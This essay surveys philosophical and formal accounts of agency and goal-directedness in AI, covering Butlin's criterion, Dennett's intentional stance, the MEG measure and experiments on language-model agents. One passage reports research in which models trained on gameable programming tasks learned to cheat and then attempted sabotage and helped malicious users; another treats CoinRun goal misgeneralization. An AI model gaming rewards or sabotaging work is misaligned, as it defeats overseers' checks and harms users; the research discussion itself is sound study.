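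Butlin accepts the same kind of result for a supervised copy of a reinforcement learner. Anyone who knows what DQN would do in each state of a game could train a second network to give the same outputs. He argues that DQN's learning itself responded to instrumental value, whereas instrumental value affected the copy only through where its training data came from. He also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first.

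There are two obvious ways to avoid these results. One is to count only systems that can still learn as agents. Butlin finds this view somewhat attractive but rejects it because he thinks the theory should explain actions by what caused them. The other is to look for reasoning at the moment of choice. Butlin objects that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much of this, so we would have trouble telling them apart. Both replies are reasonable if we want to explain how behaviour arose. But to predict whether the thermostat will adapt to new insulation, we need to know whether it can still learn, and its past makes no difference.

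### Language models

In 2022, Butlin denied that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM were agents. They had learned to predict the next word of existing texts, where the correct word was always available as feedback and the model's prediction didn't affect its next input. When people use such a model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so planning ahead would be useful, but its training didn't reward this. Even a model that considered possible continuations would not be an agent if it did so only to predict the next word better.

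By then, developers had already begun to add reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, the model writes one answer to one prompt and gets one score, based on what people prefer. This looks like a bandit problem if the whole answer counts as a single output, but if every word counts as an output, it is an episode in which each word affects the inputs that follow. Butlin returned to the question in *The Agency in Language Agents*. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides on that paper, he accepts that this training can ground sensitivity to instrumental value at the level of words, although it rewards single answers rather than whole conversations.

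He had earlier treated a sentence as one output when discussing translation programs that compare several complete sentences before outputting one. The two judgements are compatible, because no word is final until the translation program outputs the sentence, while a chatbot builds on each word it has already produced. But this makes the chatbot's agency depend on counting its own unfinished answer as part of its environment.

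More recent training makes that choice less important. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model on mathematics and programming problems by rewarding correct answers, which a program could check. The model wrote out long reasoning first, and the reward for the final answer changed the probability of all the steps before it. This resembles Monte Carlo control, in which a program plays whole episodes and averages the total reward that followed each action. Butlin counts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency, even though the program doesn't represent which states its actions lead to. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on real-world programming tasks, for a model that can run tests repeatedly until they pass. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report (2025) likewise describes training by interaction with real and simulated environments. When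 such a model runs a command that changes a file, it affects what it reads next, so its actions affect its surroundings even if we don't count its own words as part of them.

By Butlin's criterion, models trained like this are agents, so his 2022 verdict doesn't apply to them. But not everything they write is necessarily an action. A model's spelling probably comes from text prediction, while its habit of running the tests before finishing may come from reinforcement. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), however, argue in *Transforming Agency* that training leaves such models structured by purposes but doesn't make them genuine agents.

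The supervised copy now exists in practice too. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by its models, to train smaller models with supervised learning alone. Leaving aside any earlier reinforcement learning in the smaller models, under Butlin's criterion the original is an agent but the copy is not, even though it solves problems in much the same way. A user who gave both the same programming task would notice a difference in skill, but would hardly conclude from it that only one was an agent.

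### Butlin's later work on agency

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, distinguishes several forms of agency and argues that some reinforcement learners act for reasons. These systems build a model of what follows from each action and use it to search for the best one, so they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts Butlin's notion of learned sensitivity to instrumental value, but only as the minimal form of planning, one of five dimensions of agency. Dung denies that searching a model amounts to acting for reasons. He argues that the reasons must belong to the system itself, because otherwise the brain's unconscious calculations about how to move an arm might count as intentional actions. He considers it sufficient for a system to have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons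 and revise them.

In the paper on language agents, Butlin restates his criterion to cover changes made while a system is in use. An agent must be able to modify itself in response to information about its goals, in ways that make it more likely to reach them over several steps, so one lucky change isn't enough. A plain text predictor becomes a borderline case, because it can adapt to the text of a conversation. Butlin considers the 25 characters in *Smallville* to be agents. Park and colleagues built this simulated town in 2023, and each character combines a language model with a memory, a list of goals and a routine for drawing conclusions from past events. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and collected their suggestions. Butlin's clearest case of an agent is Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in the next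 one.

The party is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model trained on many stories about parties could write the invitations without any sensitivity to whether they helped. Reflexion at least receives feedback on what worked. Butlin considers it an open empirical question whether language models have learned to choose outputs that serve a stated goal, or mainly to imitate people who do. He also denies that the characters' goals are desires. In his view, a system must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent as a set, but the characters' designers fixed their goals, and the characters' reflections revise their memories but not their goals.

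Some evidence of means-end structure comes from models' stated preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presented language models with chains of events in which one state leads to others with certain probabilities. If a model values the earlier states as means, its preferences should match the value of what those states are likely to lead to. The match was closer in larger models. It disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that realistic causal links between the events matter. But the study measured stated preferences rather than actions, and a text predictor could have picked up this pattern from people. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin says that some seemingly evaluative states in language models appear to come more from modelling personas, or characters, than from reinforcement learning.

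### Functions given by designers and users

Text prediction can give functions to a network's parts without giving the network a goal. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like selection to satisfy teleosemantic theories of representation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read off from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. If training preserved these states because they helped the model predict moves, they may have the function of tracking the board, and a state that marks a white square as black is a mistake. But the model has only learned to continue the list, so continuing it with a losing move would not be a failure if the player made that move. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that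 language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have stable enough dispositions to act.

People give functions to most machines by designing or using them for something. Hurshman argues in *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024) that such intentions can't replace training history as the source of functions for the inner parts of opaque neural networks. A clockmaker puts in a spring because she believes it will drive the hands, but engineers usually have no such belief about a particular part of a network, because the part took shape during training. Basing functions on intentions doesn't ascribe them too freely, but it may be too narrow. Unless something besides intention can supply a function, these parts would have none, even where researchers can show what they contribute.

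*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract on what gives the internal states of AI models their meaning, replies that people's intentions can give components functions indirectly. A system has a *deployment function* to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component has the function of doing F if doing F contributes to the system's deployment function, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so on this view forming the plates is the minerals' function.

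A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only text prediction. According to the abstract, this view of function suits researchers who study a network's internal workings, since they usually want to know how it performs its present task and why it fails. That is often true, but they also look for behaviour nobody wanted. If training rewarded a model for cheating on tests, it may have preserved a part of the model because that part helps it cheat. The part then has a function on a training-history account, but it has no deployment function unless somebody uses the model to cheat.

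The proposal handles most of the trivial cases well. A leaking hose and a marble in a bowl have no deployment function unless somebody finds a use for them, and few people would object to saying that a candle flame lit for reading has the function of giving light. But the proposal is liberal in a different way, because use is enough to give something a function. A chatbot acquires the function of writing fraudulent emails as soon as a criminal uses it for that, and a safety mechanism that makes it refuse then fails by the criminal's standard but works by the developer's. Broken components are also a problem, because on the literal definition a part that has stopped contributing seems to lose its function, like the weak heart on the organisational account. The abstract describes such a part as failing to make its "characteristic" contribution, but that standard must come from how the part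 used to work or how similar parts work elsewhere.

A system can have a function without having a goal. A hammer's function is to drive nails, but the goal belongs to the person using it. Similarly, when a company deploys a model to answer questions, the company has a goal, but whether the model has one is a separate question.

### What CoinRun's training leaves open

Under Butlin's criterion, we can sometimes conclude that a system has a goal without knowing which one. In the classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and pits, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program still avoided the enemies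 and pits but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The program counts as an agent because its training took account of later rewards. Its goal can be described as getting the coin, since the coin brought the reward. Running past the coin is then an error, like the bird's pecking at a red bead. Its goal can also be described as reaching the end of the level, in which case it succeeds. The second description fits the system-property theory better, because the program reaches the end persistently and by many routes.

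In training, weights that led the program to the right received as much reward as weights that led it to the coin, so the rewards did not favour one set over the other. Someone who ascribes goals by training history could still say that the goal is the coin, because the game never rewarded reaching the wall. This would explain why going to the wall counts as a mistake, but we couldn't use the goal to predict where the program will go. Reaching the wall is not an exact description of the goal either, because a program that has that goal and one that only heads right would behave alike in these levels.

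More varied training can help. Langosco and colleagues found that the program ignored the coin much less often when they placed it at random in even a small share of the training levels. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues reported a method that reached the displaced coin without any reward information from the new levels. Using simpler grid games, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that the program was more likely to learn the intended goal when training concentrated on levels where it fell furthest short of the best possible score. So the problem in CoinRun isn't inevitable. But rewards can only distinguish between two possible goals in situations where pursuing one earns more reward than pursuing the other, and designers may not think of every such pair of goals.

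A similar problem occurs in language models. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes models trained on programming tasks where cheating could earn the reward. The models learned to cheat, and in other settings they attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Both versions of the training rewarded cheating, so nobody could have predicted from the rewards alone which models would attempt sabotage.

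## Goals as the description that best predicts behaviour

The rewards used in training may not determine whether a program will run to the coin or to the wall. Someone who mainly wants to know which it will do could ignore the training and ascribe whatever goal best predicts the program's behaviour. In Daniel Dennett's account of the intentional stance, such predictive success is a criterion for having goals at all.

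We take the intentional stance when we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict it this way and can't predict it as well by simpler means.

### Prediction with and without goals

Dennett contrasts this strategy with two others. On the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics. On the design stance, we assume it will do what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how its parts work. A chess program is too complicated for the physical stance, and even its programmers may not be able to predict its moves from its design. But if we assume it wants to win, we can be fairly sure it will take an undefended queen.

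We can take the intentional stance towards anything, so Dennett's criterion has to be comparative. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. We could say a thrown stone wants to reach the ground, but then we would need to explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path, and Newton's laws predict the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict much the same behaviour. At the other extreme is a neural network from the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

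This sensibly implies that the marble in the bowl has no goal, since physics predicts its motion better than any goal does. But it also makes having a goal depend partly on who is predicting. A being with unlimited memory and speed could predict a chess program atom by atom and would have no use for goals. A defender of Dennett can answer that this being would still miss what the program has in common with a completely different program that also plays to win. That seems right to me, though it changes the criterion from what a given observer needs to which descriptions are short and accurate.

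### Utility functions that fit anything

The comparison with simpler descriptions is essential because some goal will always fit behaviour that has already happened. Researchers often represent a goal by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the system is taken to prefer. If a utility function gives 1 to whatever the system actually did and 0 to every other history of behaviour, the system has done as well as it possibly could. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any behaviour is consistent with having coherent preferences, and credits the point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, whose utility function returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does. If maximising some utility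 function were enough for having a goal, the marble, the flame and the leaking hose would all have goals.

A different trivial function comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from a system's behaviour what rewards it is pursuing. Stuart Russell in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with every policy, or rule for choosing actions (recounted in Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*). If no action is ever rewarded, all actions are equally good, so whatever the system does is optimal.

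Neither function helps us predict behaviour. The zero reward is compatible with any behaviour. The twitching creature's function allows only what the creature actually does, but we can't write it down until we know what that is. Saying that the creature wants to twitch exactly as it does therefore doesn't help us predict its next twitch.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a more general result of this kind. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist may ascribe to the system the goal of making some event happen at least once, along with beliefs about its surroundings, provided its behaviour would be optimal given that goal and those beliefs. They show that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial.

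They also show that such a description can pick out a system uniquely only if the system is deterministic. Suppose a system makes a single choice, going left or right at random, and this is optimal for its supposed goal. Left and right must then be equally good, so a system that always went left would also be optimal, and the goal doesn't distinguish the two systems. Systems with limited memory can be exceptions, because acting at random can be better for them than any fixed rule.

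McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength of their approach that several interpretations can fit one system. They study what it means to behave *as if* one were an agent, and they leave open whether real agency requires more. This is reasonable for their purpose, but consistency with a goal is then a very weak condition. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also test for consistency instead of predictive success, but they also check whether the system's internal states change as beliefs about hidden facts should, and whether its outputs are the best given those beliefs and the goal. This test is stricter, but whoever applies it still has to supply the goal.

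### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device when we describe it by a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, and an agent when we describe it by a goal and assume that it mostly chooses the best action for that goal. They begin by giving the two kinds of description equal probability. After observing some behaviour, they apply Bayes' rule:

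P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

*M*_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and *M*_d is the same average over the device descriptions. One rule that fits perfectly therefore raises an average only slightly if that average also includes trillions of rules that don't.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in the square ahead. That gives 24 possible situations with four moves available in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible devices. An agent had one of four possible goals, one for each balloon, and could make mistakes. The table gives the penalty for each description, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the path. A lower penalty is better, and a difference of 1 makes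 one description about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

| Path | Penalty as a device | Penalty as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Slowly to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
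| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, by a little |

For the straight path, the difference of nearly 7 makes the agent description about 900 times as probable. The slow path took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still looked like an agent's path because no simple reactive rule would have led to that balloon. These verdicts match what most people would say.

These classifications depend heavily on the list of goals, however. The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their minds. Without that allowance, its penalty as an agent is 92.1, and it is classified as a device. They also remark that one might be tempted to say the triangle following the walls wants to avoid them, but this wasn't one of the four goals.

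Adding a fifth goal, to follow the exact circle that the triangle took, would reverse the first verdict. Suppose that under this goal a single move is best at each of the 25 steps. The formula averages over every possible rate of mistakes, which gives the path a probability of 1/26 under this goal. Dividing the initial weight equally among five goals reduces this to 1/130. The triangle's penalty as an agent is then at most 4.9, far below its penalty of 18.0 as a device.

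The natural remedy is to give complicated goals less weight. Orseau and colleagues suggest 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the description in bits. If we applied this to the new goal and left the device side unchanged, the device would win again as long as the goal took at least 22 bits to describe, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. This formalises Dennett's demand for a simpler description, and it works well against goals that merely copy the behaviour.

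But the length of a description depends on the language we write it in. In a general programming language, any agent can be redescribed as a device by writing a program that contains a planner and the agent's goal. The planner adds a fixed length, so the agent description can never be shorter than the device description by more than that length. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalising devices for computing time, which suits observers with limited time. But their scheme doesn't penalise agents for the computing time they spend on planning, and they warn that "everything may look like an agent" as a result. Their solution is to double the penalty for the length of a goal, which may work, but someone has to choose that setting.

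### The maximum-entropy measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they ask how much a goal improves our predictions rather than whether a system is an agent. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. They calculate their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, in three steps:

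1. Choose a decision, such as which way the mouse goes, and a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the maximum avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
3. Find which of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse, and compare that prediction with a uniform guess.

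In symbols,

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(*D* | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(*D*)|) ) ].

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, and the maximum is over the policies π* found in the second step. *D* is a decision, Pa_D is what the mouse can observe when making it, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over the mouse's actual behaviour. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

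Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction is a policy that also does so 90% of the time, and its average log-probability is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325.

A uniform guess between two options scores ln 0.5 = −0.693, so the gain for a mouse that goes to the cheese 90% of the time is about 0.37 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gives a gain of 0.69 nats, the most possible for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random gives 0. Missing the cheese one time in ten therefore reduces the gain by almost half. At 80%, an example that MacDermott and colleagues work through, the gain is only 0.19 nats.

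The second step avoids a fault in a simpler method, which would put the utility function straight into a standard formula for imperfectly rational choice. Utilities of +2 and −2 describe the same preference as +1 and −1, but that formula would predict a more consistent mouse from the larger numbers. A mouse that always went to the cheese would therefore seem more directed at it if we doubled the utilities. MEG gives the same score in both cases. It gives a score of 0 to any goal that the system's decisions can't affect.

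MEG measures how much evidence the behaviour provides, so the maximum score grows with the number of decisions. Ten choices between two options can provide at most 6.9 nats. Evidence is also weaker when a goal is easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested a program that had to cross a windy grid to a goal area without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 nats to 18.9, because more of the possible policies would have done well. When they searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour instead of assuming the official one, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The program was heading for the nearest squares of the larger area, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better.

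Less intuitively, a mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37 for the goal of getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident either, and they note that one could give such behaviour a negative score.

A bigger difficulty with using MEG as a criterion is that it measures only how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. A marble rolling down through honey always moves towards the bottom of the bowl. If we count its direction at each moment as a decision between two options, it gets the maximum score for the goal of being at the bottom. Dennett would exclude the marble because physics predicts its path at least as well, but MEG doesn't compare the goal with a physical description. We can refuse to call the marble's movements decisions, but we would need a reason other than MEG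 for doing so.

### Always going left

Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, no more often than a mouse moving at random, so it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese. But if "being on the left" is an allowed goal, it gets the maximum score.

| Mouse | Score for getting cheese | Score for being on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
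| Goes to the cheese 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |

So which things the measure excludes depends largely on which goals we allow as candidates. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if we allow goals about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal, just as the twitching creature did. They therefore think we would learn little from measuring how far a language model is directed at the text it outputs. They allow only goals about other variables, such as where the mouse ends up.

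That excludes the emptiest goals but not the goal of being on the left, because that goal is about the mouse's position. Perhaps that goal shouldn't be excluded, since some animals do prefer one side of a cage. We could test whether this mouse does by blocking the direct way to the left and seeing whether it takes another route. But the mouse in the example makes only one choice, so its score can't depend on what it would do when blocked.

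The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. If the cheese had always been on the left, the mouse that always goes left would have scored 0.69 for both goals, rather like the program in CoinRun. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different parts of an environment. They suggest that we might separate true goals from spurious ones by altering the situation and observing how behaviour changes, but leave this to later work.

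### Frame-dependence and the rock

Abel and colleagues argue that such dependence on our choices is unavoidable. They divide Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's 2009 definition of agency into four conditions and claim that we must make a choice before we can apply each one. They call these choices together a reference frame.

We have to decide where the system ends. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which we might or might not count as part of the person. We also have to decide which variables to include in our causal account, since this can determine whether the system is the source of its own actions. Then we need a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Finally, we must decide which changes count as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts in one sense, even though the rule itself never changes.

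Abel and colleagues use some deliberately silly cases in their argument about goals. We can view a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be said to have the goal of doing so. Together with the zero reward, these cases show that behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal. We also need a criterion, such as a preference for simple goals or a test of how useful the description is, and they describe the choice of criterion as arbitrary.

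Abel and colleagues are clearly right that we have to add something, but I doubt that the choice of what to add is always arbitrary. Sometimes dependence on a frame is a defect in a particular method. Their point about causes relies on a method for finding agents in causal models that Kenton and colleagues published in 2023. Kenton and colleagues said themselves that its results are relative to a choice of variables. MacDermott and colleagues show that the method finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeller labels certain variables as "mechanisms", although the models with and without those labels are essentially the same. MEG gives both models the same score, so at least this dependence was avoidable.

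We can also distinguish the broken thermostat from a working one by turning the dial. Suppose the dial is at 18°C half the time and at 20°C the other half, and each device can set the room to either temperature. The broken thermostat gets the maximum score for keeping the room at 20°C and 0 for matching the dial, while the working one does the reverse. Both have a goal by this measure, but the goals are different, which matters to anyone using the dial.

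### The mouse without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, attack MacDermott and colleagues' definition more directly. They offer three cases in which acting at random is indistinguishable from pursuing a goal:

- A mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese, so every strategy for getting cheese is equally good.
- A stone takes the mouse's place. It can't move, so whatever it does is the best it can do.
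- A black hole takes the place of the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

Rajcic and Søgaard think these cases show that the definition is too permissive unless we qualify it. They concede that the rule about goals a system can't affect may already deal with the stone. They think the black hole is harder, because whether the mouse can affect its utility depends on how we set up the model.

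I think the formula deals with all three. If both of the mouse's moves lead to the same utility, its average utility is the same whatever it does, and the most random way to achieve it is to choose each move with equal probability. The best prediction is then the uniform guess, and the score is 0 however we draw the causal arrows. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score available to the mouse without cheese, so all its behaviours count as equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of 0 means that none of them is evidence of a goal.

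The case without cheese seems more troubling as an example of the opposite fault, missing a goal that exists. A hungry mouse might search every corner of the grid methodically and still score 0 for the goal of getting cheese, because there is none to get. Scheffler's seekers of the Holy Grail would also score 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept that finding no evidence of a goal in the measured variables doesn't prove there is no goal. If we let the cheese appear in some trials, the mouse's search would count as evidence of the goal.

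Rajcic and Søgaard's other objections are harder to answer. One concerns how finely we describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. We can always add another condition and ask whether that is part of the goal too. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues makes this problem worse. When a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its MEG score is at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. MEG therefore can't show that a mouse wants to eat the cheese rather than just to be where the cheese is.

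Another objection concerns systems that respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The best move for each depends on how the other chooses, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. We could hold one mouse's behaviour fixed and treat it as part of the other's surroundings, but then we would learn little about how the other would respond if its rival changed tactics.

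Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They think such a measure shows how well a formal model fits a system, not a property that the system has by itself. They are also sceptical of looking for goals in a network's internal states, and would prefer to observe how AI systems behave in realistic simulations. They still accept using the measures in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions prominently. MacDermott and colleagues similarly advise treating a score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides for goal-directedness.

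### Stating the frame in advance

A measurement can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both speeds are correct, and anyone who measures from the same frame will get the same answer. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the mouse's options, the allowed goals and the trials will both calculate 0.37.

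The comparison has limits. Physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues admit that they don't yet have a rigorous definition of a frame for agency, let alone rules for converting between them. An observer can also choose a frame after seeing the behaviour and include exactly the goal that fits. This is how the twitching creature got its utility function, and how adding the fifth goal made the circling triangle count as an agent.

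The remedy is to state the frame first and then test the goal on new cases. Suppose we say in advance that the rock has the goal of reaching the foot of the hill. If we dig a hollow halfway down, we would expect a rock with this goal to try to get out, whereas from physics we would expect a slow rock to stay there. The rock stays, so the description with a goal has predicted worse than the one without. The goal of convincing observers that it is a rock can't fail in this way because it is compatible with anything a rock might do, which also makes it as useless for prediction as a reward of zero.

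Abel and colleagues themselves suggest, following Dennett, that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. If so, we can test the choice of frame, and it is no more arbitrary than the choice of variables in any other science. Researchers already state part of the frame when they give a system a task. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) scores an agent's moves against the best policy for a stated goal.

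Stating the frame doesn't make the criterion strict, however. If "giving the correct label" is an allowed goal, then an image classifier like AlexNet has that goal, for much the same reason that AlphaGo's network counts as having the goal of winning. The goal is much shorter to describe than the network's weights, and it predicts how the network will label new pictures. A perfect classifier with AlexNet's 1,000 categories would score 6.9 nats on every picture, ten times as much as the mouse that always finds the cheese. But we couldn't infer from this score that the classifier would turn on a light to see a dark picture better, since it can only output labels. To find out whether a system will look for another route when the obvious one is blocked, we need a frame that includes situations where the obvious route is blocked and others are available.

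## Experimental tests of goal-directedness in language-model agents

A language model that does badly at a task may lack the skill for it, or may have the skill and not use it. A success score doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither does the maximum-entropy measure, which depends only on how well a goal predicts what the system does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal stated in its prompt.

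### Unused abilities

Their measure is

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀]).

R is the score on the task, and E is its average. π is the model's actual behaviour, π₀ is random behaviour, and π* is the best behaviour possible with the model's abilities. A model that makes full use of its abilities gets 1, and one that does no better than chance gets 0.

In one task, the model has three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the highest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about 10%, so it needs to take several. To estimate the model's ability, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured as carefully in the tower task as it did with the single block.

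With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make one of 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but its towers average only 16.2 cm, it has achieved 1.2 cm of a possible 1.8 cm gain over random choice, so it scores 0.67. A model that measures less well and could average only 16.2 cm would score 1 for towers of the same average height.

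In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on this task and three others that involved arranging blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor arrangement. Encouragement in the prompt narrowed the gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash but did not close it.

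Combining several skills may itself be a skill that the separate tests don't measure, but Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to do the whole task. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the measure seems to capture something fairly general about them. But the researchers excluded runs that a model hadn't finished after about 100 steps, which may inflate the smaller models' scores. They also excluded reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies, so the scores are a poor guide to more recent agents.

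Some of these tests disrupt the model's work after it has begun. When it builds its two towers, each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, so the model must notice misplaced blocks and move them. In a separate test, a tower of 15 blocks collapses at a preset height, and the model can rebuild it or give up. Both test persistence, but they are less informative about plasticity because the model always keeps its usual means of building, even though the blocks differ from run to run.

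The only control was random behaviour, and a very simple program could do better than most of the models. For example, a program could measure every block exactly once, whatever the task, and stack the two with the highest readings. It would measure as accurately in the larger task as in the separate test, so it would score about 1. The formula gives full marks to any system that uses all its abilities, as simple programs do. Similarly, a program that keeps adding blocks until 15 are standing would rebuild the fallen tower for ever. We can use the measure to judge how hard a system tries if we already accept that it has the goal, but not to find out whether it has one.

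### Maps and plans inside a model

Another approach is to look for the goal in the model's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines this with a test of behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a full view of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model chose a move on a shortest route about 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It always did so when there were no walls, but only 67% of the time in mazes.

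Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. This is good evidence of plasticity, but the only disturbances along the way were the model's own mistakes. A fixed list of moves would fail this test, but a rule of always stepping towards the goal would perform perfectly in the open grids, and an ordinary route-finding program would perform perfectly in all of them.

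The model did much worse when fog hid squares it had not yet come near. It retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps and returned to dead ends. The researchers left the fog version out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked skill or goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues' separate tests address this difficulty.

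When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time, though it might have favoured that route even without the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

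The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network, to recover a map of the grid from the model's activity. Before the model began to reason, the probe could identify the contents of roughly 70% of the squares, and its estimate of the goal's position was on average less than two squares off. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% would have been right on the recovered map.

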